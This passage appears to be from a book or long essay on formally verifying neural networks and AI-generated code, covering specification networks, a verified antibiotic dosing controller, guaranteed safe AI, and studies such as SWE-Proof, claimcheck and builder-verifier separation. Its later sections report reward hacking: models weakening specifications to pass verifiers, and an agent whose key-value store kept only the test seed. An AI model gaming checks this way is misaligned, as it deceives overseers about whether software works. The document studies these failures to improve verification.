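Tramèr and colleagues used digits because, at the time, nobody could train networks to be robust to such large changes in other images. Certificates for photographs usually cover much smaller changes, so they are less likely to include a picture of something else, though they still can. Tramèr and colleagues cite research in which changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 levels made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain.

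### Using one network to specify another

The same lack of a formula makes it hard to prove that a self-driving car slows down for stop signs. A conventional specification would have to describe stop signs in terms of pixels, covering all their possible positions, shapes and angles. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) points out that anyone who could do that would not need machine learning to detect the signs.

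They propose using a second network in the specification. If f controls the car and g is a network trained to detect stop signs, the property becomes:

for every image x, if g(x) = "yes" then f(x) = "decelerate"

A verifier can handle this, because f and g are both mathematical functions. Xie and colleagues call g a *specification network*.

Let T be the set of images that really contain a stop sign, G the set in which g detects one, and B the set in which the car brakes. People want T ⊆ B, but the proof shows only G ⊆ B. The first follows from the second if T ⊆ G, which means that g never misses a stop sign. Nobody can prove that without a definition of T, and g was needed because there isn't one.

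| The image | g detects a sign | g detects no sign |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a stop sign | The proof guarantees braking | The proof guarantees nothing |
| Contains no stop sign | The property demands braking anyway | The proof guarantees nothing |

If g never detected anything, every controller would satisfy the property vacuously. If g were a copy of the sign-detecting part of f, both would miss the same signs. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different design. They also suggest that regulators or inspection bodies could supply specification networks, so that the company being inspected does not choose its own standard. As with two teams writing specifications, using separate networks helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and both may miss a sign covered in snow.

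Xie and colleagues tried the method on small networks that classify digits and traffic signs. One property required the classifier to recognise every image that the specification network assigned to a given class. On digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every case but one, where it ran out of time. On traffic signs, it proved the property for all the networks. Xie and colleagues believe this is because the traffic sign images had only 16 × 16 pixels. It is surprising that two separately trained networks would agree on every possible image, including pure noise, so it would be worth checking that each specification network assigns enough images to the class for the proof to be informative.

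A specification network can also exclude irrelevant inputs. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and engineers learn little about driving from a counterexample made of static. An *autoencoder* is a network trained to reproduce its inputs, and it usually does this badly for inputs unlike its training data. Xie and colleagues use one to limit a property to images that it reproduces well. The guarantee then may not cover an unusual but real road scene, because the autoencoder may reproduce it badly.

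### The "perfect generalization" assumption

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, applied a similar idea to a network from Audi. The network takes a camera image and calculates the next point the car should drive to and the direction the car should face. They wanted to prove, among other properties, that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

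They trained a small classifier to recognise right-hand bends from the values in one of the last layers of Audi's network, rather than from the image. The verifier then only has to analyse the layers after that point, which makes the problem manageable even though the whole network is very large.

The proof needs an assumption that Cheng and colleagues call "perfect generalization". They require the small classifier to be right about every image in its training data, and assume that it is also right about every other image. This is almost certainly false for real classifiers, so they also describe a weaker guarantee. If γ is the probability that an image shows a bend to the right and the classifier misses it, the safety claim holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network also behaves safely on the training images.

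That number can be misleading when bends are rare. Suppose 5% of images show a bend to the right, and the classifier misses 4% of those bends. Then γ is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, and the guarantee holds with probability 99.8%. But when the car is in such a bend, the proof leaves out one image in 25.

The proof also assumes that the values in the chosen layer stay within the range that Cheng and colleagues observed on the training images, which came from one section of a German motorway. A monitor can check this while the car is driving and warn if a value leaves the range. No similar monitor can check whether the classifier has missed a bend, because that would require a better way of recognising bends.

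With these assumptions, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network does not suggest steering far left in a bend to the right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on, and suspected that the network was at fault. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the small classifier did little better than chance. They explain that the last layers tend to discard information the network doesn't need for its output. The small classifier also relies on the early layers of Audi's network, so if those layers fail to register a bend, the classifier is likely to miss it too.

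### A dosing controller with a proof for the whole loop

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little leaves the infection untreated, and too much can damage the kidneys. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose a dose every 12 hours from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They wanted to prove that the concentration never exceeds a limit, C_safe, however long the treatment lasts.

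They began with a model of the patient. It treats the body as a single container that absorbs each dose and then eliminates it. After a dose D, the concentration from that dose at time t is

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where kₐ is the rate of absorption, kₑ the rate of elimination and V the volume in which the drug spreads. The concentration rises to a single peak, at time ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ), and then falls. Twice the dose gives a peak twice as high, so the peak is K·D for some constant K that depends on the patient.

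Under the system theorem, if the patient's concentration starts at or below C_safe, and doses are at least as far apart as the time a dose takes to reach its peak, then the total concentration from all the doses never exceeds C_safe, however many doses are given.

Sirman and colleagues then asked what the network has to do for this theorem to be true. If f(c) is the dose it gives at concentration c, the answer amounts to:

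for every c from 0 to C_safe, f(c) ≥ 0 and c + K·f(c) ≤ C_safe

The peak rise from the new dose must not exceed the gap between the current concentration and the limit. Suppose the limit is 20 and every 100 mg raises the peak by 1. At a concentration of 12, the network may give at most 800 mg. If the concentration has fallen to 9 by the next dose, the network may give at most 1,100 mg.

The proof that joins the two statements uses induction on the number of doses. Suppose the total has stayed within the limit until the next dose is due. By then all earlier doses have passed their peaks, so what remains of them can only fall. The new dose adds at most C_safe − c, so the total stays within the limit until the dose after that, when the same argument applies. This is the kind of invariant that the ACAS Xu networks lacked. The condition concerns one output at a time, but Sirman and colleagues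 derived it from the behaviour of the whole system.

Splitting the proof this way also suits the tools. Network verifiers can handle the condition on f because it is linear in c and f(c), but they cannot reason about exponential curves or unlimited periods of time. Tools that follow a network and its surroundings forward step by step can analyse the loop, but their approximation errors build up, so they cover only a limited period. Sirman and colleagues therefore proved the system theorem in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks proofs written by people. They credit Teuber and colleagues with a closely related method for aircraft collision avoidance, which derives the condition on the network from an existing proof about safe manoeuvres.

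### What the Vehicle language does

People may accidentally prove one condition in a network verifier and assume a different one in a proof assistant. *Vehicle* is a specification language designed to prevent this. Users write the condition once, and Vehicle translates it into queries for the network verifier Marabou and a statement that the proof assistant Rocq can use.

Vehicle also handles unit conversion. The dosing network receives a temperature of 38 °C as a number that shows how far 38 is from the average temperature in the training data. Sirman and colleagues wrote the permitted range in Vehicle as 36.5 to 40 °C and defined the conversion separately, so that Vehicle applies it automatically. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes a general form of this problem, the *embedding gap*. The objects a program works with, such as patients or aircraft,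 must be converted into lists of numbers for a network, and a proof about those numbers is useful only if the conversion is right.

Vehicle does not remove every mismatch. Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities, so Sirman and colleagues had to change the condition they verified. The changed version requires a dose greater than zero at every permitted concentration, including C_safe, where any dose would exceed the limit. They resolved this conflict by requiring the dose to be below a tiny threshold when the concentration is within 1% of the limit, and by treating doses below that threshold as zero. The guarantee therefore applies to a system that withholds those doses, not to the network's raw output.

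Rocq also accepts Marabou's result as an axiom. Marabou does not supply a proof that Rocq could check, so an error in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could make the system theorem false.

### What the dosing proof assumes about the patient

Everything else depends on the patient model. The constants kₐ, kₑ and V differ between people, and someone has to supply them before the verifier runs. Suppose the true volume V is 20% smaller than the supplied value. Each dose then raises the concentration 25% more than expected, so the 800 mg in the example adds 10 instead of 8, and the total reaches 22. The network still satisfies its condition for the supplied values and the proof is still valid, as in Jackson's example of the lift with a worn brake.

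The model also describes oral doses. Hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections through a drip because the gut absorbs very little of it. Sirman and colleagues describe their equations as simplified and say that the method applies to any oral drug, so it may be better to read the result as being about oral drugs in general.

The theorem has a gap when a patient already has some of the drug in their blood, because its formula for the total counts only the doses that the controller gives. If a patient starts at 12 and the first dose adds 8, the real concentration could approach 20, but the formula counts only 8. The gap looks repairable by adding the starting amount to the total and letting it decay. If the body has already absorbed all of that drug, the starting amount can only fall, and the same induction works.

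The theorem also covers only overdoses. A controller that never gave antibiotics would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, because they built it to demonstrate the method.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed this general pattern for much more capable AI systems, under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. In their proposal, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

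The dosing controller is a small example, with the equation for drug concentration as its world model, the limit C_safe as its specification, and Marabou and Rocq together as its verifier. Bak and Tran also had all three parts, and they used their verifier to show that the system failed.

A quantitative guarantee has to include the chance that the world model is wrong. Suppose the verifier shows that the probability of harm in the model is at most δ. If the probability that the world departs from the model in a way that matters is at most μ, then the probability of harm is at most δ + μ. When δ is one in a billion and μ is one in a hundred, this bound is about one in a hundred. Better proofs would barely lower it because they reduce only δ, and reducing μ requires better knowledge of the world.

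Critics such as Andrew Dickson doubt that the approach can give strong guarantees about the physical world, because proofs can cover only approximate models of it. This is close to Fetzer's argument, and the same reply applies, that a conditional guarantee is worth having if there is good evidence for the condition. The reply is convincing for aircraft flying in straight lines and curves, whose motion engineers understand well. It is weaker for patients, whose bodies differ, and weaker again for systems that affect the world mainly by influencing people.

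Another objection is that harm is hard to specify. A limit on drug concentration is a single number, but people recognise harm in many cases without being able to define it, as they do with stop signs. If the specification relies on a learned component to recognise harm, the guarantee covers only the harm that this component recognises.

Supporters can answer that a safety proof still carries over from an inexact world model if the model allows for everything that could really happen, even if it also allows for things that couldn't. Refinement works the same way. One could also restrict the AI system to tasks for which good models exist, and switch to a simpler backup when measurements no longer fit the model. Cheng and colleagues' monitor does part of this by warning when the network's internal values leave their usual range. But a more cautious model makes safety harder to prove, so a useful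 system may fail to qualify. A monitor also can't warn about effects it wasn't built to measure, including any that nobody thought of.

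## What changes when a language model writes the code and the specification?

In most of the cases so far, people wrote the specification, and the proof took them a lot of work. Language models can now write the code, the specification and the proof, and one did much of the work on lean-zip.

Some machine-checked proofs are already too long to read. An OpenAI model settled Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, the proof was 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, and a later version in Lean was 1.2 million lines. Lean checks those lines, so people need to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses.

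Models still fail at most hard proofs. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open Erdős problems to prove or disprove in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them. Proofs about everyday code are usually much easier, and as they take less work to produce, more of the remaining risk is that the statement proved doesn't express what was intended.

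### A proof of the wrong problem

In November 2025, Aristotle, a system from the AI company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124, which is about writing whole numbers as sums of distinct powers, in Lean. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explains that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. Nobody noticed this until Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, tried Aristotle on the problem. It found and formalised a proof within hours.

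The proof is valid, but it solves a weaker problem than the one Erdős presumably meant. Alexeev believed that the Lean statement matched the conjecture on the website that collects Erdős's problems, or was slightly stronger. If so, the mistake was already in the English text, and comparing the two would not have revealed it. Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom, who runs the website, had to work out the most sensible version of each problem because Erdős sometimes stated them unclearly.

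In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked the Lean community whether the result on Erdős problem 124 was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm that the statement was right. Mathematicians apparently did not count the result as a full solution, since *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes problem 728, which was resolved later, as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. The easy proof of problem 124 was still useful because it exposed an omission that readers had missed.

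### Why a weak specification pays

Suppose a model writes both the code and the specification, and it earns a reward whenever a verifier accepts its work. Weakening the specification never makes a passing program fail and may make a faulty one pass, so the model can earn more reward by writing a weaker specification. In the extreme case, the specification allows any behavior, so every program passes.

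*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason that AlphaVerus, a system that generates verified code, tries to write a trivial program that meets each new specification. If AlphaVerus succeeds, the specification is too weak.

### 500 bug reports and their specifications

A model may also write a weak specification simply because it has misunderstood the task. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, studied how well a model specifies fixes for real bugs. They started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the fix that the developers adopted and with hidden tests that any new fix has to pass. With the help of language models, Ma and colleagues added:

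- a formal specification of the corrected behaviour;
- axioms about existing functions that the fix calls but does not change;
- a version of the fix that provably satisfies the specification;
- a version with the original bug, which has to fail verification.

They did this in three verification languages, Nagini, Velvet and Lean. They tested the axioms by running the real functions, and used mutants and other models to look for faults in the specifications.

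Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on all 500 issues under several conditions. The ranges in the table cover the three languages.

| What the agent had | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The issue | Passing the hidden tests | 85.0% |
| The issue | Passing, with no detected difference from the developers' fix | 58.2% |
| The issue and a verifier, with the agent writing its own specification | Passing the hidden tests | 83.8–85.6% |
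| The same | Passing, with a proof that matches the patch | 84.0–85.4% |
| The issue and the location of the fix | Passing the hidden tests | 88.2% |
| The issue, a verifier and a correct specification | Passing the hidden tests | 94.0–96.2% |
| The same | Passing, with a proof that matches the patch | 93.6–95.0% |

The agent's patches passed the tests on 85.0% of the 500 issues. That share fell to 58.2% after an audit in which a model looked for inputs that distinguished each patch from the developers' fix. The audit therefore overturned nearly a third of the passing patches. Ma and colleagues give this figure as 26.8%, which is the share of all 500 issues. Some of the differences may be harmless, since an issue can allow more than one fix.

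Writing its own specification gave the agent no clear advantage. Receiving a correct one raised its success rate by about ten percentage points. Knowing where to make the change accounts for about three of those points. The correct specification also contained information about what people wanted, because the models that wrote it had seen the developers' fix and the hidden tests. For example, one public bug report proposes limiting certain thresholds to at most 1, but the hidden test requires the first threshold to be infinity, which the agent could not have worked out from the report.

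With a specification in structured English, the agent did even better on the hidden tests, at 97.8%, but only 80.0% of the issues also passed the audit. Ma and colleagues conclude that a specification has to be formal to close the gap left by tests. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they judged the formal versions by a proof against the specification and the English version by a search for differences from the developers' fix. That search can also find differences in behaviour that the specification allows.

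When an agent wrote its own specification, a successful proof was almost no evidence that its patch worked. In one Nagini run, the agent's code verified for 498 of the 500 issues. Of those patches, 429 passed the hidden tests (86.1%) and 69 failed. The two patches that did not verify also passed, so the success rate for all 500 was 86.2%.

In another experiment, the agent had to write only a specification and a small program that satisfied it. Three model auditors, who could see the developers' fix, accepted 56% of the specifications on average. About 13% of the specifications rejected correct behaviour. The most common fault, in 42.5%, was covering only part of the behaviour the issue required.

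Bad specifications and bad patches tended to occur together. When the agent wrote both the specification and the patch, the auditors rejected 92.3% of the specifications it wrote for issues it failed to fix and 50.5% of those it wrote for issues it fixed.

### Two outcomes where there should be three

One of the 69 failures concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Django has a form field where visitors choose a day, month and year. According to the bug report, a visitor could crash the server by sending the year 1234567821345678, which is too large for Python's date function.

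The existing code already handled impossible dates, such as 31 February, by joining the three numbers with hyphens. The agent extended this treatment to oversized numbers. Its specification has two outcomes: the function returns a date if the date function accepts the numbers, and a "fallback" if it does not. The developers' fix distinguishes three cases:

| Input | Developers' fix | Agent's patch | Agent's specification |
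|---|---|---|---|
| A real date | The date | The date | Date |
| 31 February 2017 | 2017-2-31 | 2017-2-31 | Fallback |
| 1 January 1234567821345678 | 0-0-0 | 1234567821345678-1-1 | Fallback |

The original code violates the specification by crashing on the last input, so the specification is not vacuous. But it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of bad input or cover the text the function returns, so the developers' fix and the agent's patch both satisfy it. Nagini accepted the agent's proof on the first attempt. The patch then failed the hidden tests, one of which requires exactly 0-0-0, a value the form rejects as an invalid date. More proving would not have helped, because the agent had discarded the distinction when it chose what to model.

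The bug report, as Ma and colleagues quote it, describes the crash but does not mention 0-0-0. To write the correct specification, the agent needed to ask what the form should do with an oversized year or work it out from the rest of Django. It printed 1234567821345678-1-1 while testing its patch, but treated this only as evidence that the crash was fixed. In a separate run, the same model distinguished all three cases when it described the date function, but merged two of them when it specified the result.

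### Translating a specification back into English

Someone who has just read "remove the front element" may expect a formula to do that and overlook that it removes the last one. Amster and colleagues designed claimcheck to avoid this bias. One language model sees only the formal specification and describes it in plain English. Another model, the judge, compares this description with the original requirement.

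In one of their examples, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array a and return the result, c. The specification says:

`a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`

For the array 4, 7, 9, this requires the result 4, 7, but the correct result is 7, 9. The first model wrote that c contains all elements except the last, and the judge detected the conflict.

To test the method, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements. Of these, 362 contain specifications in Dafny, a language for verified programs, and 2,872 contain mathematical theorems in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Most of the defective pairs come from deliberate edits, such as changing a number or negating a theorem. A judge could score well just by spotting edits, so the collection also includes 1,029 harmless rewrites, such as adding a double negation.

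All 182 defective Dafny pairs still pass verification. They come from CloverBench, an earlier collection of textbook programs that requires this by design:

- For 62 pairs, the edit changes only the English requirement. The specification and the code stay the same, so the proof remains valid.
- For 60 pairs, the edit changes the specification in a way that the original code still satisfies, for instance by weakening it.
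- For 60 pairs, the edit changes the specification and the code together, so they still agree with each other.

A verifier checks the code against the specification, not the English requirement, so it can accept code and a specification that agree with each other but not with the requirement. Because CloverBench selected pairs that verify, the 182 cases show that such defects are possible but not how common they are.

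Each score below is the mean of the percentage of faithful statements that a method accepts and the percentage of defective ones that it rejects. In both baselines, a single model receives the requirement and the formal statement together.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, simple question | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| One model, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
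| claimcheck, with the same list | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

On Dafny, the simple baseline rejected 20% of the faithful specifications and missed a quarter of the pairs with an altered requirement. Claimcheck rejected about 8% of the faithful specifications and missed 5.5% of all the defective pairs. If one specification in ten were defective, claimcheck would flag about 170 of every 1,000 specifications at these rates. About 75 of those would be faithful, and claimcheck would miss five or six defective ones.

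The averages don't show that Claimcheck missed more of the defective theorems on Lean than a single model with the list did (11.6% versus 4.1%). Claimcheck still scored higher overall because it raised fewer false alarms. Someone who worries more about missing defects than about spending time on false alarms might prefer the single model.

Hiding the requirement from the first model helps. When Amster and colleagues showed it the requirement, claimcheck's detection of defects fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. But the whole procedure helps strong judges much less than weak ones. When the judge was Gemini 3.7 Flash and also saw the formal statement, claimcheck was within about a point of the single-model baseline that had the list.

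Direct comparison did better than back-translation in an earlier study, Mathesis. Amster and colleagues report that the study used Lean statements written by models and labelled by hand. Direct comparison scored 0.85 and back-translation scored 0.65, where 1 is perfect. Mathesis used a different model, DeepSeek-V3, but the result raises the possibility that back-translation works less well on natural mistakes than on artificial ones.

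Claimcheck can also only be as good as the written requirement. It probably would not have caught the Django error from the bug report alone, or noticed that Erdős had left out a hypothesis.

### A store that kept nothing

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two mismatches that can remain after a perfect proof. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people intend and the requirements they have written in the specification. The *model gap* is the difference between the real world and the environment that engineers have modelled, and it consists mainly of false or missing assumptions about the environment.

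In the main example, an AI agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version handled about six times as many requests and passed every correctness test. But the test program generated its values by a fixed rule from a starting number, called a seed. The agent's store kept only the seed and recalculated each value when a test requested it, so it would have lost any real customer's data.

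Krentsel and colleagues find both gaps here. The requirements did not require the store to keep whatever value a client supplies, and the test values were predictable, unlike real ones. Whether a proof would have exposed the trick depends on its assumptions. The agent's program violates the specification "after a client saves v under the name k, asking for k returns v" if the environment model allows every possible v. If the model allows only the values that the test program generates, the agent's program satisfies the specification, and a verifier would be right to accept the proof.

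In another example, only the requirement was wrong. An optimiser was supposed to balance work among the parts of a neural network, but it improved its score by giving some parts no work.

Models can also widen the gaps by inventing requirements or facts about the environment. For verified code, an invented fact might be an axiom that misstates how a library function behaves, which is why Ma and colleagues tested their axioms on the real functions.

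Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in general, nobody can certify that either gap is closed while people's wishes and the world keep changing. They make an exception for narrow properties, such as an 8-bit adder returning (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs, where engineers can state both the requirement and all the possible inputs exactly. The exception does not cover the adder's timing or power consumption, which would need their own requirements and models.

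For other systems, they recommend releasing software gradually, monitoring important assumptions and limiting the damage it can do. If people reject how the software behaves in use, engineers should revise the requirements, the model or the tests and rebuild it. Adding more AI reviewers is not enough if they all read the same incomplete documents.

### Separating the builder from the verifier

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose that an agent's own tests should never count as sufficient evidence for releasing its software. They distinguish four gaps:

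| Gap | What may not match | Their remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What people need and the written specification | An independent verifier reports ambiguities, and a person approves what the evidence must show |
| Conformance | The specification and the program | Independent tests, with proofs for critical parts |
| Evaluation | The specification and the tests that the builder can see | The verifier keeps its tests hidden from the builder |
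| Model | The assumed environment and the real one | Incidents in use lead to new checks |

Krentsel and colleagues use "evaluation gap" differently, to mean any case where a check accepts a program that violates its written requirements within the modelled environment. A sound proof closes both that gap and the conformance gap in Sion and April's scheme.

Ma and colleagues' proofs close the conformance gap only for code in a verification language. The real patch is in ordinary Python, and the researchers rely on tests and model auditors to compare it with the verified version. Claimcheck can narrow the requirement gap by comparing two documents, but people still have to decide whether the English one is right. None of the four proposals closes the model gap. Testing axioms on real functions narrows it, and what remains has to be addressed with evidence from use.

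A person approves the list, called a *Verification Contract*, before the builder writes any code, so the builder cannot adjust the claims to fit its program. The contract's clauses state what the evidence must show, for example that no user can obtain another user's document through a direct request, a search or an export.

Sion and April did not test the contract itself. They gave verifiers the specification of three small services and measured how many of 46 deliberately inserted faults their tests detected:

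| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected, average over five runs |
|---|---|
| The builder (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 85.1% |
| The same model, without the builder's conversation or tests | 95.4% |
| A different model (GPT-5.5), also without them | 85.1% |

Starting afresh helped, but switching to GPT-5.5 did not. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so the switch may have failed to help because GPT-5.5 was weaker at the task. The builder's final programs were correct in every run, so the study measures how well the tests detect artificial faults, not whether they would have stopped a bad release.

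The verifier also found some ambiguities. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in one service. When the verifier that used the same model as the builder worked from the specification before seeing the code, it flagged two of them in most runs. No verifier flagged the question of whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, which is left open in Sion and April's example of a contract.

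Independent tests can be wrong too. The same-model verifier's tests would at first have blocked 14 of 15 correct programs, mainly because Sion and April's software could not run some of them. After they fixed this, the tests would still have blocked eight. A person who saw only the verdict "block" could not have known that the programs were correct.

### Can people review the specifications instead?

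On an optimistic view, people no longer need to read generated code because a short specification contains everything that matters. Sion and April make a version of this argument for their contract, whose length depends on the number of requirements and risks rather than the amount of code.

For small changes, the specification can be longer than the code. The typical fix in SWE-bench Verified adds four lines and removes two, while the typical file containing its formal specification has 100 to 151 lines, depending on the language. In Nagini, the specification takes up about 29 of those lines on average, and the rest is mostly code and comments. One reason for the difference is that a patch records only a change, but a specification has to describe the resulting behaviour. Ma and colleagues checked some of their material by hand but considered reworking all of it impractical, so they relied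 on automated checks for the rest.

People do find faults when they read specifications carefully. Bursuc and colleagues (cited by Amster and colleagues) read the specifications in their own benchmark for verified code and found that about a tenth were too weak and a further sixth were poor translations of the task. Careful reading is therefore worthwhile, but these counts leave out any faults the readers missed.

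Language models are not yet dependable judges of specifications. In Verus-SpecGym, another study that Amster and colleagues cite, a model judge missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that a program caught by running them on examples. The auditors who rejected the two-outcome specification for Django had seen the developers' fix, but a reviewer of new software would have no fix to look at.

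None of the four proposals measures how well people review generated specifications in practice. Sion and April say a user study is still needed to find out whether their reports improve release decisions. Krentsel and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on automation, and that those who handle only the rare difficult cases may lose the practice they need to judge them.

As with sorting, people may find examples easier to judge than formulas. A Django developer might overlook the missing outcome in the agent's specification, but could quickly say whether a year of 1234567821345678 should produce 0-0-0 or 1234567821345678-1-1. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that agents search for inputs on which plausible readings of a requirement give different results, and ask people to decide. Finding those inputs is difficult because an agent that has already merged two cases has little reason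 to ask about the difference. The question is more likely to come from a person or a model that has not seen the agent's specification.
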